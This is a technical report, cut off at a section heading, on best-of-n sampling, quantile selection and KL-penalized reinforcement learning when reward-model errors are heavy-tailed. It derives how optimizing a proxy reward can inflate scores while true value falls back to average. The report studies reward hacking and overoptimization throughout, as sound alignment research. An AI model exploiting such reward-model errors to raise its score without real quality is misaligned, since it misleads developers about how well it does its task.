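# Best-of-n sampling, KL-penalized reinforcement learning and quantile selection when reward errors are heavy-tailed

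## Proxy scores, heavy-tailed errors and three ways to select

Best-of-n sampling, top-quantile selection and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty are three ways to get better outputs from a system using only an imperfect score. Most recent work on them concerns language models. A developer wants helpful or true answers but cannot have people check every one, so uses a cheaper automatic score instead. All three methods shift the system towards outputs with high scores, including those whose scores are high by mistake.

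The general warning about proxy scores is Goodhart's law, which began in economics. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law doesn't cover how quickly the measure fails or how much good it does first. Both depend heavily on how often the score is wrong by a huge amount and how much weight the method puts on the very highest scores.

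### True value, proxy score and error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give an everyday case. Nobody knows how to put "being a good scientist" into numbers, so institutions count citations. Picture a committee that hires this way. The pool of applicants, before anyone looks at a citation count, plays the part of the *base policy*, written π0: the distribution of outputs before any selection or training on the score. Each applicant has a *true value* V, how good a scientist they really are, and V has mean μ across the pool. The citation count, put on the same scale, is the *proxy score* U. The difference between the two is the *error* X, so that

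U = V + X.

An applicant who contributed little to one enormously cited paper but is listed as an author has a large positive X. The committee's *true gain* is the mean true value of the applicants it picks minus μ, the mean it would get by picking at random.

The language-model case has the same parts. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* discusses qualities such as a response's helpfulness, which people can judge only by careful checking. OpenAI therefore trains a separate *reward model* to predict human preferences, and uses its predictions as the proxy. The base policy is the language model's distribution of answers to a prompt, V is an answer's real helpfulness, and X is the error in the reward model's score. Everything below is about one fixed prompt, and for many prompts one averages the results.

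The equation U = V + X only defines X, so any assumptions are about the distribution of X and its relation to V. The simplest assumption is that X and V are independent, which several theorems in this field require. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use this decomposition in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and acknowledge that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

Picking the top score selects partly for value and partly for positive error, so the winners' errors tend to be positive even when errors average zero over the whole pool. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item. How much of a top score comes from value and how much from error depends on how heavy the tails are.

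### Light tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how the chance of exceeding a level t changes as t grows. A distribution is *light-tailed* if this chance falls at least as fast as some exponential, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Formally, Kwa and colleagues call X heavy-tailed when e^(ct) · P(X > t) goes to infinity for every c > 0. The most familiar heavy tails are power laws, with P(X > t) ≈ t^(−ν). The exponent ν is the *tail index*, and a smaller ν means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when ν ≤ 2, and the mean is also infinite when ν ≤ 1.

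The table compares a Gaussian, an exponential and a power law with tail index 2 (Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom). One unit is a standard deviation for the Gaussian, the mean for the exponential, and the scale parameter for the power law, which has no finite standard deviation.

| Chance of exceeding | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law, ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 in 741 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 21 |
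| 10 units | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 203 |
| 30 units | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹⁷ | 1 in 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1 in 1,800 |

The Gaussian and power-law figures at 10 units come from Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). The rest are calculations made for this reference. At 3 units the exponential and power-law figures are practically the same, so someone looking only at errors of ordinary size would have trouble telling the two distributions apart. At 30 units the figures differ by a factor of about six billion. Going from 10 units to 30 makes a power-law error only about nine times rarer, because 3² = 9.

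Taleb uses the comparison to criticize two partners of an investment fund who excused a result as a "10 sigma event". If there was even a tiny prior chance that the data were not Gaussian, an event that size makes it almost certain that they were not. Likewise, a single reward model error ten standard deviations from the mean is a good reason to stop modeling the errors as Gaussian.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), up to a scale factor. The tail is Gaussian-like when θ = 2, exponential when θ = 1, and heavy when θ is below 1, but every power law has a heavier tail than any of these. "Heavy-tailed" therefore covers fairly mild distributions as well as extreme ones, and a result about power laws need not hold for all of them at the same rate.

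The tails of V and X determine how much a high score reveals about true value. If V and X are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same spread, the most likely way to reach a score of U = 10 is for each to contribute equally, and the expected true value is 5 (own calculation). With heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues note, a large sum of two independent draws is most likely to come from one extreme draw, not two fairly large ones. If only X is heavy-tailed, the extreme draw is nearly always the error, so an enormous score gives almost no information about V. In the limit, the proxy score rises without bound while the true gain goes to zero, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

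A real reward model returns scores from a finite range, so its errors cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. This definition seems right in practice, because nobody selects hard enough for a very distant cutoff to matter.

### Three selection rules

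*Best-of-n*, the simplest of the three methods, draws n outputs from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The committee would interview n random applicants and hire the most-cited one.

*Top-quantile selection* draws at random from the fraction q of base-policy outputs with the highest scores. With q = 0.01, the committee would list the most cited 1% of the pool and choose one of them at random. An agent that acts this way is called a *quantilizer*. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Taylor's paper on it. Taylor was worried about agents that maximize an incompletely specified goal, such as an agent told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

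*Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty* changes the system itself, where the other two can leave it alone and only filter what comes out. Training adjusts the model to raise its mean score, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The *KL-penalized optimum* is the policy that maximizes

mean proxy score − β × (KL divergence from the base policy).

It is an idealization, since actual training may stop somewhere else. Selection gets stronger as n grows, as q shrinks and as β shrinks.

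### Density ratio and KL divergence

The *density ratio* of an output is how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the base policy. The *KL divergence* is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, taken under the new policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat:

KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π0(y) ).

Suppose a model answers a question plainly 99% of the time and with a joke 1% of the time, and a new policy jokes 10% of the time. The density ratio is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for a joke and 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91 for a plain answer. The KL divergence is 0.9 · ln 0.91 + 0.1 · ln 10 ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

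Now suppose the second outcome is much rarer, one in a million, and the new policy produces it 1% of the time. Its density ratio is 10,000, and the KL divergence is 0.01 · ln 10,000 + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats (own calculations). The largest density ratio is a thousand times higher than before, but the KL divergence is lower, because it uses the logarithm of the ratio and gives this outcome a weight of only 1% in the average. A cap on KL divergence therefore restrains rare outputs much less than a cap on the density ratio does, which accounts for much of the difference between the three schemes.

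OpenAI notes that restricting a policy to a subset of its outputs produces a KL divergence from the base policy equal to minus the logarithm of that subset's base probability. If the base policy jokes one time in a hundred, a model that always jokes has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

### One formula for the true gain

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, noticed that best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum both multiply each output's probability under the base policy by a non-decreasing function of its score. Top-quantile selection does the same, with a function that is zero up to a threshold and constant above it.

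Replacing each score with its quantile u, the fraction of base-policy outputs that score lower, puts the three methods on a common scale. If scores have no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, whatever the score distribution. Each method then amounts to a weight w(u), the ratio of its output density at quantile u to the base policy's.

The other ingredient is the *calibration curve* Q(u), the mean true value of outputs whose score is at quantile u. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis of best-of-n on this curve. If the proxy is any good, Q rises over most of its range. The concern is how Q behaves near u = 1, where it is hardest to estimate from a finite sample.

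The gain follows in a few steps. The mean true value under the new policy equals the base-policy average of V times the density ratio. All outputs at the same quantile get the same ratio w(u), so only their mean true value, Q(u), matters, and the new mean is the integral of Q(u) · w(u). The weights integrate to 1, because they describe a probability distribution, so μ can go inside the integral:

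**true gain = ∫₀¹ (Q(u) − μ) · w(u) du.**

Cheng Gui and colleagues give this identity for best-of-n, and the same steps work for any scheme whose density ratio depends on the score alone. The identity separates the proxy's faults, which affect only Q, from the choice of scheme, which affects only w. A scheme loses value exactly where it puts weight on quantiles with Q(u) below μ.

| Scheme | Weight w(u) | Largest weight |
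|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n · u^(n−1) | n |
| Top-quantile selection | 1/q above quantile 1 − q, zero below | 1/q |
| KL-penalized optimum | proportional to exp(score at u / β) | depends on the highest score |

The best of n draws lands below quantile u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The first weight is the derivative of that probability, n · u^(n−1). It never exceeds n, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this to bound how far best-of-n can multiply a reward model's errors. Top-quantile selection puts all the probability on a fraction q of the outputs, which makes each of them 1/q times as likely.

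Deriving the third weight takes one more step. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective, so U − β · ln(density ratio) must have the same value for every output. Solving for the ratio gives a constant times exp(U/β), the form that Zhang and colleagues and many others start from. The constant is one over the base-policy average of exp(U/β). If U is heavy-tailed and unbounded, that average is infinite for every β, and no optimum exists.

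A perfect proxy, U = V with V uniform on [0,1], provides a check on the formula. In this case Q(u) = u and μ = 0.5. Best-of-4 gains ∫ (u − 0.5) · 4u³ du = 0.30, picking at random from the top quarter gains 0.375, and the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.25 gains 0.27 (own calculations). These settings use different amounts of selection, so the gains can't yet be used to rank the methods.

The table also doesn't show that best-of-n and top-quantile selection depend only on the *ranks* of the scores, while the KL-penalized optimum depends on their *magnitudes*. Cubing every score, for example, would not change which outputs the first two methods choose. With β = 1, the KL-penalized optimum gives an output scoring 2 about 2.7 times the weight of one scoring 1. If the reward model overrates the better output by ten points, so that it scores 12, the factor rises to about 60,000, even though the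 ranking of the two outputs is unchanged.

Those magnitudes may not mean anything. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch observe that such choices determine a reward only up to transformations that preserve order. The usual training method gets magnitudes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Where that assumption is wrong, the KL-penalized optimum depends on magnitudes that the data don't determine. Replacing the reward with its quantile u makes the weight proportional to exp(c · u) for some constant c. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch show that best-of-n comes very close to this policy in how often it beats a random base-policy output for a given KL divergence.

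### The glitch example

One example illustrates all three schemes. Every output has a true value V, uniform on [0,1], so μ = 0.5. With probability 0.999 the proxy is perfect and U = V. With probability 0.001 the output triggers a glitch and scores H = 100 regardless of its true value, which is still uniform on [0,1]. The glitch could be a rare string of characters that makes a reward model give a very high score whatever the rest of the answer says. The error is zero for ordinary outputs and between 99 and 100 for glitches. Because glitches are rare, the mean proxy score under the base policy is only about 0.6.

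All glitches tie at 100, and a random draw breaks the ties, the convention that Cheng Gui and colleagues also follow. The glitches then fill the quantiles from 0.999 to 1 evenly, and the gain formula still applies to the schemes that go by rank. For the KL-penalized optimum the ties do no harm either, because tied outputs get equal weights. The calibration curve is

Q(u) = u/0.999 for u below 0.999, and Q(u) = 0.5 above it.

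It climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then, for the last thousandth, drops to the value of a random draw.

This example simplifies a heavy tail. Its scores are capped at 100 and its large errors are all essentially the same size, whereas under a real heavy tail, larger samples keep producing larger errors. The proxy score here therefore cannot rise without limit, so the example cannot fully show catastrophic Goodhart. Its numbers are still plausible, because a power law with tail index 1.5 also puts one error in a thousand beyond 100 units (100^(−1.5) = 0.001, own calculation).

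Khalaf and colleagues built a related test from 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true value except among the top few percent of scores, where they made the true value fall as the score rose. The glitch example is less severe, because its overrated outputs are worth 0.5 on average, no worse than a single output from the base policy.

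## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n has a single setting, the number of draws n. The winner's mean quantile is n/(n+1), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. It is 0.80 at n = 4, 0.94 at n = 16 and 0.98 at n = 64. Increasing n from 64 to 1024 adds less than two percentage points to the mean, but it moves the typical winner from about the top 1% of scores to the top 0.1%. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the worst of them are among these top scores.

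### The KL budget

The winner's density ratio at quantile u is n · u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winner's own distribution:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (mean of ln u for the winner).

The winner falls below quantile u with probability uⁿ, so for the winner uⁿ is itself uniform between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a uniform variable averages −1. The mean of n · ln u is therefore −1, the mean of ln u is −1/n, and

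**KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.**

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.93 at n = 1024. For large n it is close to ln n − 1, so each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per answer to reach 10 nats.

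The KL divergence formula does not depend on the score distribution. The proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows why. An order-preserving relabeling can turn any continuous score into an exponential random variable. This relabeling loses no information, so the KL divergence equals that of the largest of n exponential variables relative to a single one. It is therefore the same for heavy-tailed scores as for Gaussian ones.

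*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete, although papers had treated it as exact for years. In its counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the score prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 2^(−n), so even for moderate n it almost always returns 1. Always returning 1 has a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the original model, and best-of-n never exceeds this however large n gets, but the formula gives 5.93 nats at n = 1024.

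The difference arises because each output occupies a stretch of quantiles from a to b, as wide as its probability under the base policy. Best-of-n returns the output with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The weight n · u^(n−1) at quantile u rises along the stretch, but the output has only one density ratio, which is the average weight over the stretch. Averaging removes some of the variation in the weight, which lowers the KL divergence.

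The size of the drop depends on how likely the individual outputs are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long answers at any practical n, because each one has a tiny probability. It can be large for short answers. If the top-scoring answer to an arithmetic question has a base probability of 5%, the KL divergence can never exceed ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, but the formula passes that level at n = 54 (own calculation). Plotting true value against the formula for such a task therefore overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the base distribution.

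No output becomes more than n times as likely, because the weight never exceeds n and so neither does its average over a stretch. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy has at most about a one-in-a-million chance under best-of-1024, whatever its score. Another policy with the same KL divergence of 5.93 nats could return that output nearly a third of the time (own calculation).

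### What one more draw is worth

Write V(n) for the mean true value of the best-of-n winner. It is the calibration curve averaged over the winner's quantile:

**V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.**

Cheng Gui and colleagues derive from it the value of one more draw. A new draw matters only if it beats the current winner, and then the expected true value changes by however much Q changes between their two quantiles. For such a jump to cross a given quantile u, the current winner must lie below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the new draw above it, which has probability 1 − u. Summing the changes in Q over all the quantiles that a jump might cross gives

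**V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).**

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n+1), so at n = 99 the value of a 100th draw depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

That factor is also never negative, so an extra draw can lower V(n) only if Q falls somewhere. Even then, V(n) may keep rising despite a small dip in the middle of Q.

If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V(n) does the same. Each extra draw multiplies the factor at quantile u by u, so the higher quantiles, where Q falls, lose a smaller share of their weight than the lower ones, where Q rises. Once the falling part outweighs the rising part, it does so for every larger n. A developer who knows that Q has one peak can therefore stop at the first n where another draw brings no improvement, because no larger n is better.

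For more complicated curves, Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. Khalaf and colleagues had made the stronger claim that, for any bounded true value, V(n) either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, but this requires a condition on Q. For example, suppose Q is 1 between quantiles 0.5 and 0.95, 1 again above 0.9999, and 0 everywhere else. V(n) is then 0.45 at n = 1, 0.75 at n = 4, 0.02 at n = 100 and almost 1 at n = 100,000 (own calculation), so it turns twice. The claim holds when Q turns at most once, which includes the usual case where true value rises with the proxy up to a point and then falls.

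### Three regimes

As n grows, the winner's quantile approaches 1, and V(n) approaches the value of Q at that quantile. Gui and colleagues derive this value by assuming that V is bounded and that the error is independent of V.

The simplest case has two equally common kinds of output, bad ones with V = 0 and good ones with V = 1. An output with score s has an error of s − 1 if it is good and s if it is bad. The odds that it is good are therefore the error's density at s − 1 divided by its density at s, which measures how much less likely the larger error is.

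The table shows the resulting chance that the output is good when the error is standard Gaussian, is Laplace with scale 1 (its density falls exponentially on both sides of the mean), or has a power-law tail of index 2 (own calculations).

| Score s | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Power-law error, ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.731 | 0.661 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.731 | 0.578 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.731 | 0.508 |

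Under a Gaussian distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is overwhelming evidence for a good output. Under a Laplace distribution, each extra unit of error makes it about 2.7 times less likely, however large the error already is, so a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 5. Under a power law, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, and as the score rises, the odds that the output is good return to what they were before scoring.

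Gui and colleagues turn this into a theorem for any bounded V. Take the logarithm of the error's density and ask how steeply it falls at very large errors. This slope, λ, is the price in nats of explaining a score with one more unit of error and one less unit of value. There are three possible outcomes:

- With Gaussian errors λ grows without limit, and V(n) climbs to the best possible value.
- With Laplace errors of scale b, λ settles at 1/b, and V(n) levels off somewhere between μ and the best value.
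- With power-law or log-normal errors λ falls to zero, and V(n) returns to μ. The same goes for tails like exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1.

The Laplace plateau equals the mean of V after multiplying the probability of each value v by exp(v/b) and rescaling. For V uniform on [0,1], the gain is 0.08 if b = 1 and 0.27 if b = 0.25 (own calculations). The second figure matches the gain given above for the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.25 and a perfect proxy, because both methods reweight outputs by exp(V/0.25). In general, as n grows without limit, best-of-n on a proxy with Laplace errors reaches the same mean V as the KL-penalized optimum with β = b and a perfect proxy.

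When the errors are Gaussian, the value V of the selected draw keeps improving on average as n grows, but further gains require far more draws. If V is uniform and the errors have standard deviation σ, the shortfall from the best value shrinks like σ/√(2 ln n), so halving it means raising n to the fourth power. Gui and colleagues suggest pursuing these gains only where draws take little compute.

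If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, Q rises for every distribution of V. For any other error density, Q falls somewhere for at least one two-valued V.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they use extreme value theory, the mathematics of sample maxima, to compare the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Whether a second draw helps depends on whether a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large n, only the tails of the score distributions matter. The effects at small and large n can be opposite, so accuracy may rise and then fall as n grows, or fall and then rise. When right and wrong answers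 have Gaussian scores with the same standard deviation σ and means one unit apart, their formula for the decline in error rate agrees with that of Gui and colleagues, which is exp(−√(2 ln n)/σ) to leading order. This is a slower decline than any negative power of n. A perfect checker would do far better, because it would fail only if all n draws were wrong.

### Unbounded value, and the independence assumption

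Real value may also have a long tail. Kwa and colleagues analyze this case for outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. Their results carry over to best-of-n because, given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the outputs that score higher. The runner-up's score is therefore the threshold, and it rises as n grows (own derivation).

Under their condition, the gain vanishes when the error X is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one, and the tail of the true value V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. For power laws, the tail index of V must exceed that of X by more than 1. This margin matters because rare outputs with very high true value can otherwise keep the mean growing. Suppose X has index 2 and V has index 2.5, on the same scale. Above a score of 10,000, only about one output in a hundred scores that high because of its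 true value. But that output's true value is above 10,000, so the mean true value at these scores is still well over 100 and keeps growing with the score (own calculation). Selecting from more samples therefore still raises the expected true value, even though nearly every selected output is overrated.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean true value grows without bound if V has no upper limit and the errors have tails lighter than any exponential. Thomas and Kwa (2023) point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that the same happens if V is heavy-tailed and its tail is much heavier than that of the error X, because V and X then trade places in the argument.

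If the error is independent of V, a more valuable output is at least as likely to pass any threshold as a less valuable one, so the outputs that pass are on average at least as valuable as the base policy's. Thomas and Kwa leave the proof as an exercise, and the runner-up argument extends the result to best-of-n. In the third regime, the gain shrinks to zero but never becomes negative.

These results depend heavily on the error X being independent of the true value V, which Thomas and Kwa give a reason to doubt. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, which would make the spread of X depend on V. Formal proofs would be an exception, since a very good one can still be easy to check. A reviewer of their post went further, arguing that the error doesn't resemble independent noise, because people usually choose a proxy that tracks the goal in familiar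 situations, and it fails in unfamiliar ones, where it may be unrelated to the goal or even opposed to it. The objection seems right, and it matters because once the spread of the error depends on true value, best-of-n can fall below μ even with Gaussian errors.

### How fast a power law undoes the gain

In the third regime the practical question is how soon the gain goes. For power-law errors with tail index ν, Gui and colleagues give the rate. At a large score s, an output of value v needs an error of s − v. The density of the error there is higher than at s by a factor of about 1 + (ν + 1)v/s. Reweighting the values of V by this factor gives a mean of

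μ + (ν + 1) · Var(V)/s.

The remaining step is to put in the winner's score. Let sₙ be the error that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. The winner's score is usually of about this size, and averaging 1/s over its distribution gives Γ(1 + 1/ν)/sₙ, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. So for large n,

**true gain ≈ (ν + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) · Var(V)/sₙ.**

For a power law, sₙ grows like n^(1/ν), so the gain shrinks like n^(−1/ν), and the selected sample returns to average sooner when the tail is heavier (smaller ν). Halving the gain takes four times as many draws when ν = 2 and eight times as many when ν = 3.

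Gui and colleagues checked the formula against direct evaluation for an output that is good or bad with equal probability. The error followed Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail with an index equal to its degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom, the true gain was 81% of the formula's prediction at n = 100, 95% at n = 1000 and 99% at n = 10,000. The absolute gain was about 0.08 at n = 1000 and 0.02 at n = 100,000 (own calculation), compared with the full 0.5 for a perfect proxy.

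In the same setting, the peak comes much earlier, at n = 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom behave like Gaussian ones up to about √ν times their scale, with each further unit of error reducing the probability density by a larger factor than the last. Beyond that point, the factor shrinks. Best-of-n starts to lose value once the samples it selects regularly have errors past this point. The reciprocal of the probability of such an error is a decent estimate of the best n, giving 4, 11 and 26 for the three cases. Tripling all errors lowers the peak but hardly changes the n at which it occurs.

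### The simulated phase map

To see the regimes at practical sample sizes, Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of three distributions of V, six correlations between proxy score and true value (from 0.5 to 0.95) and nine kinds of error. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and tracked best-of-n as n rose to 512. They counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

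In the main set of 54 combinations, V is uniform with a standard deviation of 1. Gaussian errors gave a steady rise at all six correlations, and Laplace errors never produced a clear downturn. Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one in all 24 combinations. With ten degrees of freedom the results were mostly unclear, and with thirty the curve rose all the way to 512.

The last result is consistent with the theory. Errors with thirty degrees of freedom still have a power-law tail, so V(n) must eventually return to μ, but it approaches μ only as n^(−1/30), a factor that is still 0.81 at n = 512. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the corresponding factor is 0.08. No practical number of draws would show V(n) returning to μ in the thirty-degree case, so its errors are light-tailed for practical purposes.

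A proxy that correlates more strongly with true value delays and reduces the downturn but doesn't prevent it. When the errors had 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the drop in true value between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02 standard deviations. The correlation indicates roughly when a downturn would start, but whether one occurs depends on the tail of the proxy's errors.

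When V was Gaussian, and so unbounded, the average V of the selected sample had started to fall by n = 512 in only 17 of 54 combinations, compared with 28 when V took just two values. With Gaussian V, a top score can come from a high V as well as from a large error. Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that the average must still eventually return to μ for Gaussian V with independent Student-t errors, so the missing downturns in those rows lie beyond the simulated range.

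These simulations use known error distributions, so they don't show how common each regime is among real reward models. Gui and colleagues found downturns to be rare among those. The simulations do show that a rising curve is evidence only for the values of n tested. Changing Q in only the top fraction δ of quantiles changes V(n) by at most about nδ times the range of V. If one error in 10,000 comes from a power law and the rest are Gaussian, then up to n = 100, V(n) differs from its all-Gaussian value by at most 1% of the range of V. Once n is well past 10,000, V(n) moves toward μ instead of the best value.

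### A bound on the score is not a bound on the harm

Zhang and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that best-of-n policies "do not exhibit severe catastrophic Goodhart behavior". They base this on a proof that best-of-n raises the mean proxy score by at most an amount of order (ln n)^(1/θ), assuming the score has a tail no heavier than exp(−t^θ), up to scale.

The rate comes from the tail of the score distribution, where a single draw exceeds t with probability of about exp(−t^θ). Setting this equal to 1/n gives t = (ln n)^(1/θ), roughly the highest score expected among n draws. Because ln n grows slowly, the winning score also grows slowly with n. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with policies under a KL limit, which can reach any mean score when scores are heavy-tailed.

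But the theorem bounds only the proxy score, so it doesn't show how much of the increase is real. Suppose V is bounded and the errors are independent, with a tail of exactly exp(−t^θ) for θ below 1. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies, and the mean score rises slowly but without limit. The theorem of Gui and colleagues also applies, and the true gain goes to zero. The two papers are therefore consistent, and both conditions for catastrophic Goodhart hold.

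The gain shrinks more slowly with the milder tail. Together, the two results imply that it shrinks like (ln n)^(−(1/θ − 1)) in this example. With θ = 1/2, halving the gain requires squaring n, for example going from a thousand draws to a million, while a power law with index 2 requires only four times as many draws (own calculation). If "severe" means a rapid loss, Zhang and colleagues' claim is reasonable for tails of this kind. Their theorem does not cover power laws, which have heavier tails. At a million draws, the mean top error is about 200 units for θ = 1/2 and about 1,800 for a power law with index 2 (own calculation).

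### The glitch example under best-of-n

In the glitch example, one output in a thousand scores 100 whatever its true value. With probability 0.999ⁿ none of the n draws is a glitch. The proxy is then perfect, and the winner's mean true value is n/(n+1). Otherwise a glitch wins, and its mean true value is 0.5, the same as μ. Only the first case adds anything, so

**true gain = 0.999ⁿ · (n/(n+1) − 1/2).**

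The factor in brackets is what a perfect proxy would gain, and 0.999ⁿ is the chance of getting it.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of no glitch | Mean proxy score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.990 | 1.9 | 0.405 |
| 45 | 2.83 | 0.956 | 5.3 | 0.457 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.905 | 10.4 | 0.443 |
| 1,000 | 5.88 | 0.368 | 63.6 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 6.91 | 0.00005 | 100.0 | 0.00002 |

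All figures are this report's own calculations. The gain peaks at n = 45 and then declines, as it must when the calibration curve has one peak. The mean proxy score does not reveal this decline, because it rises throughout the table. At n = 45 it is more than five times the highest true value of any output. A developer who knew the true scale would notice this, but reward model scores have no such natural scale.

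The KL column corrects for ties. At n = 10,000, the formula for continuous scores gives 8.21 nats, but the true figure is 6.91. All the glitches score the same, so once best-of-n nearly always returns one of them, increasing n barely changes the output distribution, and the KL divergence levels off at ln 1000 ≈ 6.91.

The peak is broad, with a gain above 0.44 for n between 20 and 100, so a developer doesn't need to find the best n exactly. For a general glitch rate ε, the peak lies near √(2/ε), and most of the gain is gone once n reaches a few multiples of 1/ε (own calculation). At a glitch rate of one in a million, the best n would be about 1,400, with a gain of 0.499 out of a possible 0.5.

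Past n = 1,000, the gain in this example shrinks exponentially in n, because Q drops from 1 to 0.5 in a single step and any draw beyond that step eliminates the whole advantage. Under a power law, Q falls gradually, so the gain shrinks more slowly, like n^(−1/ν).

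## Random choice from the top quantile

Best-of-n gives the most weight to the very highest scores, where the largest errors are concentrated. Top-quantile selection also favors high scores, but it multiplies the base probability of every output in the top fraction q by the same factor, from the lowest-scoring to the highest.

Taylor's 2016 paper introduced the rule for agents that choose actions. The base policy might be the distribution of actions a human would take, and MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks to zero it becomes a maximizer over whatever the base policy can produce. Outputs that tie at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

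### The cost bound

No output has a density ratio above 1/q, so π(y) ≤ π0(y)/q. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and summing over outputs gives

**mean cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × mean cost under the base policy.**

The proof assumes only that the cost is never negative. The developer doesn't have to measure the cost or even know what it is, and it may depend on the score in any way. If the base policy causes a serious accident once in a million answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, and if the answer that causes the accident gets the top score, the maximizer will cause the accident every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the rule to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has confirmed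 that any particular apple is.

The rule is also optimal when the cost is unknown. If a developer wants a policy whose mean cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's, whatever the cost turns out to be, no output can have a density ratio above 1/q, because all of the cost might fall on that output. The policy with the highest mean proxy score under this cap raises outputs to the cap in order of score, starting from the top, until the probability runs out. That happens after the top fraction q of the base policy, so the result is the quantilizer. Any other policy under the cap leaves probability on lower-scoring outputs that could be moved to higher-scoring ones.

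A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work. The general idea of staying close to a safe policy is already common, since language model training usually includes a KL penalty.

The density ratio is 1/q throughout the top quantile, so the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/q), or about 2.3 nats at q = 0.1 and 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. It is slightly lower if tied outputs straddle the cutoff. No policy with the same cap on density ratios can have a higher KL divergence.

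### From cost to true value

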